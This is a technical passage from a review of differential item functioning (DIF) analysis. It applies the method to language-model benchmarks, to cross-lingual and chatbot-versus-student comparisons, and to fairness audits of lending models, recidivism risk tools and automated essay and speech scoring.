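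The two developers' models may still behave differently despite the missing flags. If one developer's models are better at every copyright item, matching on the copyright score hides the difference. Smaller differences also remained after the separate matching. When Stewart and colleagues tested each item at the ordinary 5% level, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 94 items with the single score and 50 with the three scores, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

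They also compared models available only through their developers with models that anyone can download. The average pass rates were 78% and 51%, but no item met the strict threshold for DIF under any of the three kinds of matching. This is a large impact with no clear DIF, although with so few models the analysis could have missed some DIF.

### Close rankings between model families

DIF on individual questions matters most to leaderboard users if it changes which model comes out ahead. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested this on five benchmarks, with models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They wrote the log-odds that model m, from family f, answers item i correctly as

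aᵢ · θₘ + bᵢ + δᵢf.

Here θₘ is a list of the model's abilities, aᵢ is how much the item draws on each one, and bᵢ is the item's easiness. The last term, δᵢf, is the family's remaining advantage or disadvantage on the item. Zheng and Yang measured an item's DIF as the gap between its highest and lowest δ. They estimated the abilities without using the family labels, and chose the number of abilities by how well it predicted held-out responses. This gave between 8 and 128 abilities, depending on the benchmark and the sample.

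They then kept the half of the items with the least DIF within each subject and difficulty level, weighted them so that every subject and level counted as much as before, and rescored the models. To keep a model from influencing the choice of items it was scored on, they split the accounts that published the models into two halves. They used one half's models to choose the items and scored the other half's models on them, then swapped.

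The table shows how often two models from different families changed order when their original scores were within one percentage point of each other. For comparison, Zheng and Yang also scored the models on 1,000 random subsets with the same length and mix of subjects and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on a typical random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
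| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

A reversal rate of 50% would mean that the original order predicted the new one no better than chance, and MMLU-Pro's rate is close to that. On the first four benchmarks, the share of pairs reversed was 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points higher with the low-DIF items than with the typical random subset, and none of the 1,000 random subsets reversed as many pairs. On WinoGrande, choosing low-DIF items made no difference.

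The overall rankings hardly changed. Their Kendall correlation with the original rankings was between .900 and .948, where 1 means the two orders are identical. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families switched order, because most models are much more than a point apart.

Differences between families do not explain all of the extra reversals. On the four affected benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also changed order about 10 points more often on low-DIF items than on random subsets. Low-DIF items must therefore differ from the rest in other ways that affect rankings. The excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for models from different families, and this additional difference is better evidence of a family effect.

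The size of the effect also depends on how the analyst estimates ability. When Zheng and Yang used another estimation method, the excess on the four benchmarks ranged from 7.5 to 23.1 points. Either method may miss a relevant ability, and a model family's strength in that ability can then appear as DIF.

Rescoring raised each family's average score on some benchmarks and lowered it on others, so the results don't support a claim that benchmarks in general favour one family, such as Llama. The DIF was fairly stable, in that items that favoured a family among one half of the owners tended to favour it among the other half too. This was true even on WinoGrande, so stable DIF does not always disturb the ranking.

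The causes of this DIF are unclear. Zheng and Yang had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar items without high DIF. None of ten features, such as whether an item involved space or time, reliably distinguished the two sets. Human reviewers of exam questions flagged for DIF have also had trouble identifying its causes.

Some DIF between model families may come from preferences for certain answers. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) examines 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard and shows that models with similar overall accuracy can succeed on different questions. Adjusting for answer preferences removed some of these differences and changed the models' ranking, but distinct profiles remained. The analysis did not compare families, so it doesn't show how much of the DIF between them comes from these preferences.

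Zheng and Yang's result means that a lead of less than one point is weak evidence that one model is better, unless the order also holds on other reasonable selections of questions. They do not claim that the low-DIF ranking is more accurate or that developers should delete the other items. Some high-DIF items may measure exactly what the benchmark is meant to test.

### The same models in different languages

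When researchers translate a benchmark, the same models can take every version, so the groups being compared are languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the 250 school mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages. They also gave 103 models 400 questions in seven languages from Global MMLU, which covers subjects from business to medicine. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

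Matching is still necessary when a model is compared with itself across languages. The model may really be worse at mathematics in Swahili than in English, and then even the best-translated item will be harder for it in Swahili. Dhar and colleagues call equating the groups on ability "ill-defined" in this setting, because language itself affects overall performance.

They dealt with this by fitting a Rasch model in each language and choosing anchor items, the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They used these anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, then tested whether each remaining item was easier or harder than in English.

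On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested items had significant DIF, with a range of 34% to 63% across languages. On Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%. The share was 69% for Swahili, but between 21% and 27% for Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese. The tested items exclude the anchors, so 48.3% on MGSM is about 90 of 187 items, or 36% of the full set of 250.

The shifts were also large, with an average size on MGSM of 1.14 in log-odds, or about 2.7 on the delta scale, well into category C. A shift of that size would change a model's chance of success on an item from 50% to 24% or 76%. The true average is probably somewhat smaller, because taking absolute values makes random errors in both directions count as shifts.

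Dhar and colleagues report that the order of difficulty was more consistent across languages for science questions than for others, which they attribute to science's less culturally specific content. Yet STEM questions had the highest rate of significant DIF of any Global MMLU subject area, at 45.1%, compared with 23.5% in the humanities. Questions can stay in a similar order even when their difficulty shifts a lot between languages. The science questions may also have been closer to the models' ability level, which would make shifts easier to detect.

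As on human tests, anchor items chosen from the answers cannot reveal a difference that every item shares. If translation into Swahili made every question equally harder, the analysis would treat the whole loss as lower ability on the Swahili version. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) instead subtracts each model's English response to an item from its Chinese response to the same item, so a loss shared by every question would appear on every question. Because the comparison does not adjust for an underlying trait, the paper does not interpret the differences as conventional DIF.

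In all three DIF studies, which items are flagged depends on which differences between models evaluators count as ability. For HarmBench, they must decide whether to treat refusal as one ability or several; for model families, how many abilities to adjust for and how to estimate them; and for translations, which items to trust as anchors. More data would make the estimates more precise, but evaluators would still have to decide what the benchmark is supposed to measure. For instance, someone choosing a model for Swahili speakers should count a drop in performance that affects every Swahili question, whether or not it is DIF.

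### Chatbots compared with people

DIF can also show which exam questions are unusually easy or hard for chatbots, which is useful to teachers worried about cheating. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared chatbots with human test-takers on a 22-item school chemistry test and a 40-item university entrance exam. They ran six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, 20 times each and treated the 120 answer sheets as a group of students. For each item, they matched chatbots with people who got the same number of other items right.

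Logistic regression flagged 10 items on each test. Two chemistry experts examined the flagged chemistry items. They concluded that the chatbots did relatively well on questions with clear formal rules and avoided some common misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. The chatbots did relatively badly on questions that involved diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. These explanations are plausible, but the experts knew which group each item favoured and did not examine unflagged items for comparison.

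Mantel-Haenszel flagged 46 items, including all 20 flagged by the logistic analysis, but gave the opposite direction for every one of those 20. Because the disagreement is so consistent, one analysis probably inverted the odds ratio. The raw results support the logistic analysis. On chemistry item 16, 92% of the chatbots' answers and 43% of the students' were correct, although the two groups had similar average scores on the test. The Mantel-Haenszel analysis still classifies this item as disadvantaging chatbots.

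Zeinfeld and colleagues preferred logistic regression for a different reason. They judged Mantel-Haenszel too noisy after replacing the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times, so that any flag would be a false alarm. But by their own counts, Mantel-Haenszel flagged only about 3% of the item tests on the entrance exam, which is not excessive for a test at the 5% level. Logistic regression flagged none on that exam, though it was unstable on three chemistry items that had little relation to the rest of the test.

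This check also leaves out a more serious problem. The people in the random samples were separate individuals, whereas the 120 chatbot answer sheets came from only six chatbots. If n answer sheets come in clusters of m, and two sheets from the same cluster have a correlation of r on an item, they carry about as much information about the group's average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent sheets. With 120 sheets in clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 11. Running each chatbot more often would barely help, but adding different chatbots would.

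Researchers have also tried using language models as stand-ins for people in an ordinary DIF analysis. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference study from April 2026, prompted four models to answer a depression questionnaire as people from different demographic groups. The answers showed DIF by gender, but the pattern differed from that in human data. Simulated answers might suggest items to examine, but on this evidence they can't replace answers from real people.

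### Few, related and unusual test-takers

Methods developed for human tests are usually applied to data with many more people than items. AI benchmarks often have many more items than models, as with HarmBench's 398 items and 81 models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of estimating abilities and item curves in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

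Many IRT programs assume that abilities follow a normal distribution, but Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Benchmarks?* that this is not always true of language models. In the comparison with students, for instance, the chatbots' scores had two peaks, one for older versions and one for newer ones. With few models in between, an analyst has little evidence about how an item works at middling ability and few models to match with people at that level.

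The estimates also depend on which models are in the sample, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out. As models improve, an item can stop providing information about DIF because every model passes it. Stewart and colleagues considered four sets of refusal prompts, but the average pass rate on three of them was between 92% and 94%, so they could analyse only HarmBench.

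Models from one developer are often closely related. The 11 Anthropic entries in the HarmBench analysis include two models that appear twice, with and without extended reasoning. Stewart and colleagues warn that this may inflate the number of flags, because a quirk of one training process can look like repeated evidence from several models. Zheng and Yang reduced the problem by limiting the number of models from each owner, and their main result held when they excluded models whose names marked them as merged or adapted versions of others. But different owners may still publish models built on the same original.

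The software that estimates item curves can also introduce errors. Dhar and colleagues estimated the same curves with two methods, one of them a fast approximation called variational inference. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of .93 for difficulty in the Rasch model, but only .13 for discrimination in the two-parameter model, because variational inference pushed the discrimination values towards zero.

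Stewart and colleagues used variational inference from the same software package, and one of their single-ability models seems to have been fitted badly. The two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the data at least as well, but its error on the hidden responses was 0.470, compared with 0.330 for the Rasch model. A model with three abilities still predicted the responses better than any single-ability model, so there is still evidence that HarmBench measures more than one thing. But if the single matching score came from the faulty fit, some of the 13 original flags may reflect a poor estimate of ability rather than the mixing of different kinds of refusal. Repeating the DIF analysis with the Rasch scores would show how many flags remain.

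## Comparing a model's input features between matched groups

Hutchinson and Mitchell compare a model's features to the items on a test. The comparison fits linear models best, because a test score is usually a sum of item scores, sometimes weighted, and a linear model's output is a weighted sum of its features.

As a counterpart to DIF analysis, Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that for each feature Xᵢ and model score r, the analyst should compare

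P(Xᵢ | R = r, A = a)

between the reference group and the focal group. In their example, a model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and the analyst checks whether income differs between groups among applicants with the same predicted chance of repaying. They hoped that such comparisons would help to find the causes of unfairness in models, but they described the idea in only a few sentences and did not try it on data.

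Researchers have since brought other parts of DIF analysis into machine learning. *FairTree* (2026), for example, adapts the Rasch tree, which searches for groups with different item difficulties, to audit a model's performance in different subgroups. Hutchinson and Mitchell's proposal instead concerns the model's input features.

### The procedure and the matching variable

To carry out the comparison, an analyst

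1. chooses a matching variable, such as the model's score;
2. divides people into strata with similar values of that variable;
3. compares each feature between the groups within each stratum;
4. combines the differences into one figure per feature, for instance by weighting each stratum by its number of focal-group members;
5. asks people who know the data to review the features with large differences.

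The Mantel-Haenszel procedure works unchanged for yes-or-no features, such as whether an applicant has ever missed a payment. For numeric features such as income, the analyst can divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, which puts all the features on one scale.

The first step matters most, because each matching variable answers a different question.

| Matched on | Question about income |
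|---|---|
| The model's score | Do incomes differ between groups among applicants whom the model rates as equally likely to repay? |
| The recorded outcome | Do incomes differ between groups among applicants who repaid? |
| An outside measure | Do incomes differ between groups among applicants whom an independent assessor considers equally creditworthy? |

Matching on the model's score can include every applicant, even those the bank turned down. But if the model underrates the focal group, this pairs focal-group members with less creditworthy members of the reference group. Matching on the recorded outcome does not rely on the model's score, but the bank has repayment records only for the loans it made, and those records may be biased.

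If a good outside measure exists, matching on it avoids relying on either. In automated scoring of essays and speech, analysts can match on human ratings, and *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends feature comparisons as one check. Analysts can also match on an outside measure and compare the model's outputs instead of its features. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* considers a model biased if it gives different scores to groups whose members have the same true level of a trait, such as a personality trait.

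Some audits reverse the comparison by matching people on features and comparing the model's outputs. *FlipTest* (2019) gives an invented example in which a model's only feature is the number of prior arrests. The model rates people with no arrests as low risk and people with two or more as high risk, and chooses at random for people with one. Because the two groups have different arrest distributions, it rates about 66% of one group and 38% of the other as high risk. Among people with the same number of arrests, the rates are the same for both groups. Whether this means the model is fair depends on whether arrests are a good indicator of risk. If arrests had nothing to do with crime, there would be little reason to treat people with equal arrests as comparable.

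Groups matched on only one or two features can also differ in the others. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) analyzed data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and estimated larger disparities for non-white people with several arrests. Such estimates help locate where a model's outputs diverge, but part of the disparity may come from features the analyst did not hold fixed.

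### Why the feature gaps cancel out

Matching on a linear model's score forces the differences between groups to balance. Let the score be R = Σ wᵢXᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on feature i. Among people who score r, the average score is r in both groups, so

Σ wᵢ E[Xᵢ | R = r, reference] = r = Σ wᵢ E[Xᵢ | R = r, focal].

Subtracting one side from the other gives

Σ wᵢ (E[Xᵢ | R = r, reference] − E[Xᵢ | R = r, focal]) = 0.

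So if a gap in one feature raises the reference group's score, gaps in other features must lower it by the same amount. For example, a lender might give 2 points for every $10,000 of income and 1 point for every year of credit history. Among applicants who score 20, reference-group members average $60,000 and 8 years, and focal-group members average $50,000 and 10 years. The reference group gets 2 more points from income and 2 fewer from credit history.

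This makes it hard to say which group a gap favours. A test item that is harder for the focal group at equal ability puts that group at a disadvantage. But the same numbers from the lender's model can be described either as accepting lower incomes from focal-group applicants or as requiring longer credit histories from them.

For logistic regression, the identity applies to the log-odds, which are a weighted sum of the features. If a model transforms each feature separately before adding them up, the identity applies to the transformed features. If the strata are wide, the weighted gaps add up to the difference in average score that remains between the groups within each stratum.

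The balancing can also produce a gap on a feature that has no group difference. Take a model with the score R = X₁ + X₂. Within each group, the two features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. The reference group averages 1 on X₁ and the focal group averages 0, while both groups average 0 on X₂. Because the features vary equally, someone whose score is above their group's average is, on average, above it by the same amount on each feature:

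E[X₁ | R = r] = μ₁ + (r − μ₁ − μ₂)/2,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the group's means. The formula for X₂ is the same with μ₂ as the first term. This gives the following averages at any score r.

| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | (r + 1)/2 | (r − 1)/2 |
| Focal group | r/2 | r/2 |
| Gap | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The analysis flags both features, although the groups differ only on X₁. Focal-group members with a lower X₁ need a higher X₂ to reach the same score. The gap on X₂ is large, about 0.7 of the standard deviation among people with the same group and score. A larger sample would only make the gap more statistically significant.

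If the features are normally distributed with the same variances and correlations in both groups, the gap on feature i after matching is

gapᵢ = dᵢ − βᵢD.

Here dᵢ is the raw gap in the feature and D is the raw gap in the score. The slope βᵢ = Cov(Xᵢ, R)/Var(R) is how much the feature rises, on average, for each extra point of score within a group.

Giving X₁ three times the weight makes the result more misleading. The score is now R = 3X₁ + X₂, so D is 3, β₁ is 0.3 and β₂ is 0.1. The gap on X₁ falls to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the gap on X₂ is −0.3. X₁ causes the whole difference in scores, but the gap on X₂ is now larger in size. When a model relies heavily on one feature, matching on its score is nearly the same as matching on that feature, so the comparison tends to miss it.

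A difference spread across all the features can disappear. For example, if the weights are equal again and the focal group is 0.5 lower on each feature, then D is 1, each βᵢ is 0.5, and both gaps are 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Matching on a total test score involves the same arithmetic, which is why a biased item can make fair items look biased in the opposite direction. But on a test, the item scores have a common cause, the ability the test measures. If one group has more of this ability, and it affects all n items equally, each item has the same raw gap d. The total then has a gap of nd, and each item's gap after matching is d − (1/n)(nd) = 0. Matching has removed the difference in ability, so any gap that remains on an item comes from something other than ability.

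Independent features have no common cause for matching to remove. If there are 40 of them, with equal weights and equal variances, and the groups differ by 1 on the first feature only, the matched gap is 0.975 on that feature and −0.025 on each of the others. The false gaps are now tiny, but the results are almost the same as the raw gaps of 1 and 0, so matching has achieved very little. Leaving the studied feature out of the matching score doesn't help either. In the two-feature example, matching on X₂ to study X₁ and on X₁ to study X₂ returns the raw gaps.

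### Items are effects, but features may be causes

Social scientists distinguish measures whose indicators are effects of the thing measured from those whose indicators are its causes. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* calls the first kind reflective and the second formative. Test items are reflective, because ability affects the answers. If θ is ability, a simple model of the score on item i is

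Xᵢ = λᵢθ + eᵢ,

where λᵢ is how strongly the item depends on ability and eᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. Among people with the same θ, only eᵢ can differ. If the groups still answer differently, something other than ability must be responsible.

Income, by contrast, can be a cause of repayment. If Z is a person's tendency to repay, the model runs in the other direction:

Z = Σ γᵢXᵢ + u,

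where γᵢ is the effect of feature i and u stands for the causes that the features leave out. Two people can have the same Z with very different incomes, as long as other causes make up the difference. Such causes need not even be correlated with one another, as *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* points out. Illness and a rise in rent can both lead to default without tending to happen to the same people.

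Matching on a common cause of several variables removes the association it creates between them. Matching on a common effect creates an association between its causes, which epidemiologists call collider bias. Test developers match on the total score because it estimates ability, the common cause of the answers, even though the score is itself an effect of the answers. A model's score may be only a common effect of its features, in which case matching on it creates associations between them.

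So a model can be fair even if the groups' feature values differ at equal scores. In the two-feature example, suppose the true log-odds of repayment are X₁ + X₂ in both groups, and the model uses this formula. Every applicant's predicted chance of repayment is then correct, so people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups, and the model satisfies sufficiency. The features still have gaps of +0.5 and −0.5 between the groups at equal scores.

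If the groups are actually alike, but the lender's records understate X₁ by 1 for everyone in the focal group, the recorded features have the same distributions as before, so the gaps are again +0.5 and −0.5. But the model now underestimates every focal-group applicant's chance of repaying. Among applicants to whom it gives a 50% chance, 50% of the reference group and 73% of the focal group will repay. The feature comparison gives the same result for the accurate model and the one that underestimates a whole group, so repayment data are needed to distinguish them.

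Matching on the outcome doesn't solve the problem if a feature is a cause of the outcome. Suppose that people with high incomes repay with probability 0.9 and people with low incomes with probability 0.6, whatever their group. If 70% of the reference group and 30% of the focal group have high incomes, the shares with high incomes among people who repaid are 78% and 39%. Matching reduces the gap only from 40 percentage points to 39, although income has the same relation to repayment in both groups.

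The comparison works better for features that the outcome causes. A disease causes symptoms, for example, so the inputs of a model that diagnoses it from symptoms are much like test items. If a symptom appears in 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it in both groups, matching on the disease completely removes the gap between the groups, even if one group has the disease more often. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out more generally that when features have the same distribution in both groups at each outcome, any overall gap in them comes from the groups' different outcome rates. It also proves that forcing a model's internal features to have the same overall distribution in groups with different outcome rates puts an upper limit on the model's accuracy, so removing every raw gap is not a safe alternative to working out where the gaps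 come from.

Real differences in risk can also produce positive results in more direct tests. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing method for clinical risk models, substitutes reference-group values for features associated with a disadvantaged group and measures how much the predictions change. Legitimate differences in risk change the predictions too, so the method subtracts the change found in a disparity-free matched control for the same disease. Researchers can create such a control when they have added the disparity to the data themselves, but an auditor of a real lending model would not have one.

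It is often unclear whether a feature is a cause or an effect. A missed payment may be a sign of existing money problems, and its penalty charges may then help cause a default. *Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators* treats the same 12 risk factors for children's behaviour problems both as signs of one underlying level of risk and as parts of a combined risk. The combined measure significantly predicted behaviour problems, accounting for 21% of their variation. But a measure can predict well under either interpretation, so this result doesn't show the direction of causation.

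Many models also have no defined construct. *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (2026) criticises Hutchinson and Mitchell's mapping for starting at the scoring stage, which leaves out the earlier work of defining what a test measures and checking that it measures the same thing in every group. Developers of predictive models often skip this work and keep whatever features improve the predictions. Test developers decide what to do with a flagged item by asking whether it belongs to the construct, but a reviewer cannot judge a flagged feature this way if the model has no defined construct.

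### Evidence from prison risk tools

Researchers have applied DIF analysis to tools that predict reoffending, whose scores are simple sums of yes-or-no inputs. These tools have the linear form that the zero-sum identity assumes, although they are not machine-learning models. In 2018, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the federal prison service had not shown that its tools for predicting reoffending gave valid results for Indigenous people.

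*Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools* (Giguère, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,168 Indigenous and 19,349 non-Indigenous men whom Quebec's correctional service had assessed with the ORAC-PCQ, a tool with 24 inputs. It used a Rasch model, with risk of reoffending in place of ability. Nine inputs had moderate or large DIF. At the same estimated risk, Indigenous men were more likely to have had alcohol problems, a troubled family life in childhood, a relative involved in crime, and three or more breaches of legal obligations. They were less likely to be impulsive, to hold delinquent values, to be hostile to authority, to show little consideration for others, or to lack a positive influence in their lives. The largest difference was for alcohol, at 1.30 in log-odds, so the odds of a recorded alcohol problem were about 3.7 times as high for Indigenous men.

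The 24 differences in difficulty add up to 0.02, which is zero apart from rounding, because the analysis sets the average difficulty to zero in each group. So if alcohol problems are much more common among Indigenous men at a given level of risk, some other inputs must appear less common among them.

Some of the flags depend on this choice of scale. If we set the median difference to zero instead, all the differences shift by about 0.1. Lack of consideration for others and lack of a positive influence then fall from category B to A, while use of violence rises from A to B. The alcohol input stays well within category C on either scale.

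Giguère and colleagues suggest that if future studies keep finding higher risk scores but fewer behavioural problems among Indigenous men, this could be evidence of racial profiling. A DIF result can't show that Indigenous men have fewer behavioural problems overall, because it compares Indigenous and non-Indigenous men at the same level of risk. Indigenous men scored 10.1 on average and non-Indigenous men 8.1, so an input can be less common among Indigenous men at each score without being less common overall.

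The number of flagged inputs is also a poor guide to how well a tool predicts. Giguère and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen man who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen man who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the ORAC-PCQ, the AUC was 0.77 for non-Indigenous men and 0.72 for Indigenous men, a significant difference. On an older tool, the LS/CMI, 20 of the 43 inputs had moderate or large DIF, but the AUCs were 0.73 and 0.70, which did not differ significantly. A score can therefore predict almost equally well in two groups even when nearly half its inputs are flagged. This doesn't show that the older tool is fairer, because the LS/CMI data included only 760 Indigenous men.

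These inputs may also not behave like test items. In *A Look at the Difficulty and Predictive Validity of LS/CMI Items*, Giguère, Brouillette and Bourassa fitted a Rasch model to data on 15,961 men and found that an input's difficulty was unrelated to how well it predicted reoffending. In a Rasch model, an item's difficulty is its position on the scale, so a rare input should indicate high risk. But when the inputs are a list of causes and correlates, a rare problem is not necessarily an important one.

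*Psychometric Properties of a Risk Tool Across Indigenous Māori and European Samples* (Coulter, Lloyd and Serin, 2023) found the opposite combination in New Zealand, with few differences in the inputs but a clear difference in outcomes. The study analysed ratings of 1,812 Māori and 1,211 New Zealand European people released on parole, and 15 of the 19 inputs worked the same way in both groups. Yet in the 372 people with a full two-year follow-up, the predicted rate of reoffending was higher for Māori at every score. Two possible explanations, neither of which a comparison of the inputs could have revealed, are that the tool omits causes of reoffending that are more common among Māori, or that the police and courts treat Māori more severely after release.

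### Features that work only in combination

Comparing features one at a time can miss unfairness that comes from how a model combines them. Suppose that, among applicants who repaid, half of each group has a high income and half has a long credit history, so neither feature shows a gap after matching on repayment. In the reference group, the applicants with high incomes are also the ones with long credit histories, but no one in the focal group has both. A model that approves only applicants with both will approve half the reference-group repayers and none of the focal-group repayers.

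*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves a related result for attributions, the numbers that describe how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Even if each feature's attributions have the same distribution in both groups, the distribution of the model's outputs may differ. The outputs may also have the same distribution when the attributions don't, because differences across several features can cancel out. Checking pairs of features can reveal some of these patterns, but 50 features make 1,225 pairs, and a pattern may involve three or more features.

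Correlated features make the flags harder to interpret. If a data set contains an exact copy of X₁ that the model ignores, the copy will have the same gap as X₁, so the comparison can't show which of them affects the score. Removing a flagged feature may not help, because a retrained model can recover much of its information from correlated features. Removing a test item doesn't create this problem, because the remaining items keep their scoring rules.

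In images and text, a single input usually has no meaning that a reviewer can judge. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Even if none of them differed between the groups, testing each one at the 5% level would flag about 7,500. Real differences would be just as hard to explain, because the same pixel may show a cheek in one photograph and the background in another. Words are more meaningful, but "good" implies the opposite when it follows "not". Analysts can instead compare higher-level features, such as the size of a skin lesion or the number of grammatical errors in an essay. They must then check that they measure those features equally well in every group and that the model relies on them.

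### Using feature gaps to investigate a model

Within these limits, comparing the features of people with the same score shows how each group reaches it, which helps predict the effects of changing the model. In the loan example, applicants in both groups scored 20, but the reference group had higher incomes and the focal group had longer credit histories. If the lender raises the weight on income from 2 to 3 points per $10,000, the reference-group applicants will average 26 points and the focal-group applicants 25. A cut-off between these averages would separate groups that the old model scored equally.

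The comparison can also show which errors in the data would matter most. If many focal-group applicants earn cash that the lender doesn't record, the gap in recorded income at a given score is a good reason to check income first. Someone who knows how the lender collects its data is more likely to spot the problem than someone who sees only the data.

When people with the same score have different outcomes, the gaps in features between the groups suggest where to look for the reason. For each flagged feature, the analyst can fit a logistic regression that predicts repayment from the score, the feature, group membership, and the product of the feature and group. A clear effect of the product would mean that, at a given score, the feature relates differently to repayment in each group. If the repayment records are sound, this is much stronger evidence of a problem than the feature gap alone.

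The Quebec data give a rough example of following up flags this way. Four of the eight alcohol and drug inputs on the LS/CMI had large DIF, and all four were more common among Indigenous men at the same estimated risk. Together, the eight inputs predicted reoffending with an AUC of 0.67 for non-Indigenous men and 0.62 for Indigenous men. So these inputs add more to Indigenous men's scores than to other men's at the same estimated risk, and they predict reoffending less well for Indigenous men. That is a good reason to reconsider how many points they should carry.

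## Feature comparisons in automated essay and speech scoring

*Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring* (Zhang, Dorans and colleagues, 2017) adapted DIF to study gender differences in e-rater, the program ETS uses to score essays. Differential feature functioning (DFF) is a difference between groups in the value of a model's input feature among people who are equal on a matching variable, which in essay scoring is usually a human rater's score. Educational testing already had this counterpart to DIF when Hutchinson and Mitchell wrote in 2019 that machine learning had none.

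A program like e-rater first measures features of an essay, such as grammar, style and organization. For speech, the features might include words per minute and average pause length. A statistical model then combines the features to predict the score a human rater would give.

Comparing these features at equal human scores avoids two of the problems with comparing loan applicants' features. The features of an essay are mostly effects of writing ability, as test answers are. The human score also comes from outside the model, so the feature gaps don't have to cancel out. If H is the human score and the model's score is S = Σ wᵢXᵢ, then

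E[S | H = h, reference] − E[S | H = h, focal] = Σ wᵢ gapᵢ(h),

where gapᵢ(h) is the reference group's average on feature i minus the focal group's, among people whom raters scored h. The weighted gaps add up to the difference in machine scores between groups that raters scored the same.

Suppose a model adds 0.2 points for every 100 words and subtracts 0.1 for every grammatical error per 100 words. Among essays that raters scored 4, focal-group writers make 2 more errors per 100 words than reference-group writers and write 50 more words. The errors lower their scores by 0.2 points and the extra length raises them by 0.1, so the model scores them 0.1 lower than the reference group. The developer can see where the difference comes from and ask whether the scoring guide justifies such a large penalty for errors.

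### Screening the features of a speech-scoring model

In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) used this kind of comparison to choose features for a model that scores spoken English. They had 26,710 responses from 4,452 people, 742 native speakers each of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Each person answered six questions, speaking for up to a minute per question, and raters scored the responses from 1 to 4. Everyone took one of two test versions that ETS had given in all the regions, so differences between languages were unlikely to come from different questions.

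The scoring engine extracted 77 features of delivery (such as pronunciation and fluency), grammar, and vocabulary. None measured the content of the answer, although raters considered it.

Loukina and colleagues measured the share of each feature's variance that native language explained after accounting for the human score. The share ranged from less than 0.1% to 11%, with a median of 3.4%. They dropped every feature above 3% and refitted the model with the remaining 34.

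They judged the models by the error S − H, using three measures:

- Overall score accuracy is the share of the variance in the squared error that native language explains. Despite the name, a high value is bad, because it means the model is less accurate for some groups.
- Overall score difference is the share of the variance in the error itself that native language explains. It is high if the model scores some groups higher or lower than raters do, on average.
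- Conditional score difference is the additional share of the variance in the error that native language explains after accounting for the human score. It is high if the model gives different scores to groups that raters scored the same.

The last measure is a check for separation, with the human score as the recorded outcome.

| Model | Correlation with human scores | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
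|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 features | .71 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| 34 features | .67 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Separate model for each language | .72 | 0.3% | Not significant | 13.5% |

Dropping the features halved the conditional score difference and reduced accuracy slightly, but it more than doubled the overall score difference. Fitting a separate model for each native language removed the overall difference, but the same speech could then get a different score depending on the speaker's native language.

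The 3% rule for choosing features ignores the direction of each gap and the feature's weight in the model, though the formula above shows that both matter. The rule could remove a feature with little weight in the model, or one whose gap offsets another. It could also keep many features with small gaps in the same direction, which may be partly why a difference of 3.0% remained. Ranking features by weight times gap would be a better way to choose them.

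### Why a model blind to language can look unfair

To understand why the measures disagreed, Loukina and colleagues simulated models whose behaviour they knew in advance. One gave random scores. Two added random noise to the human score, so they had no information about language beyond what that score contained. The last used only the speaker's native country and the country where they took the test.

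| Simulated model | Correlation with human scores | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0 | 18.9% | Not significant |
| Human score plus moderate noise | .83 | 5.8% | Not significant |
| Human score plus slight noise | .97 | 1.2% | Not significant |
| Countries only | .44 | 0.2% | 20.7% |

The unmatched measure flags all three models that are blind to language, and almost clears the one that scores people by country.

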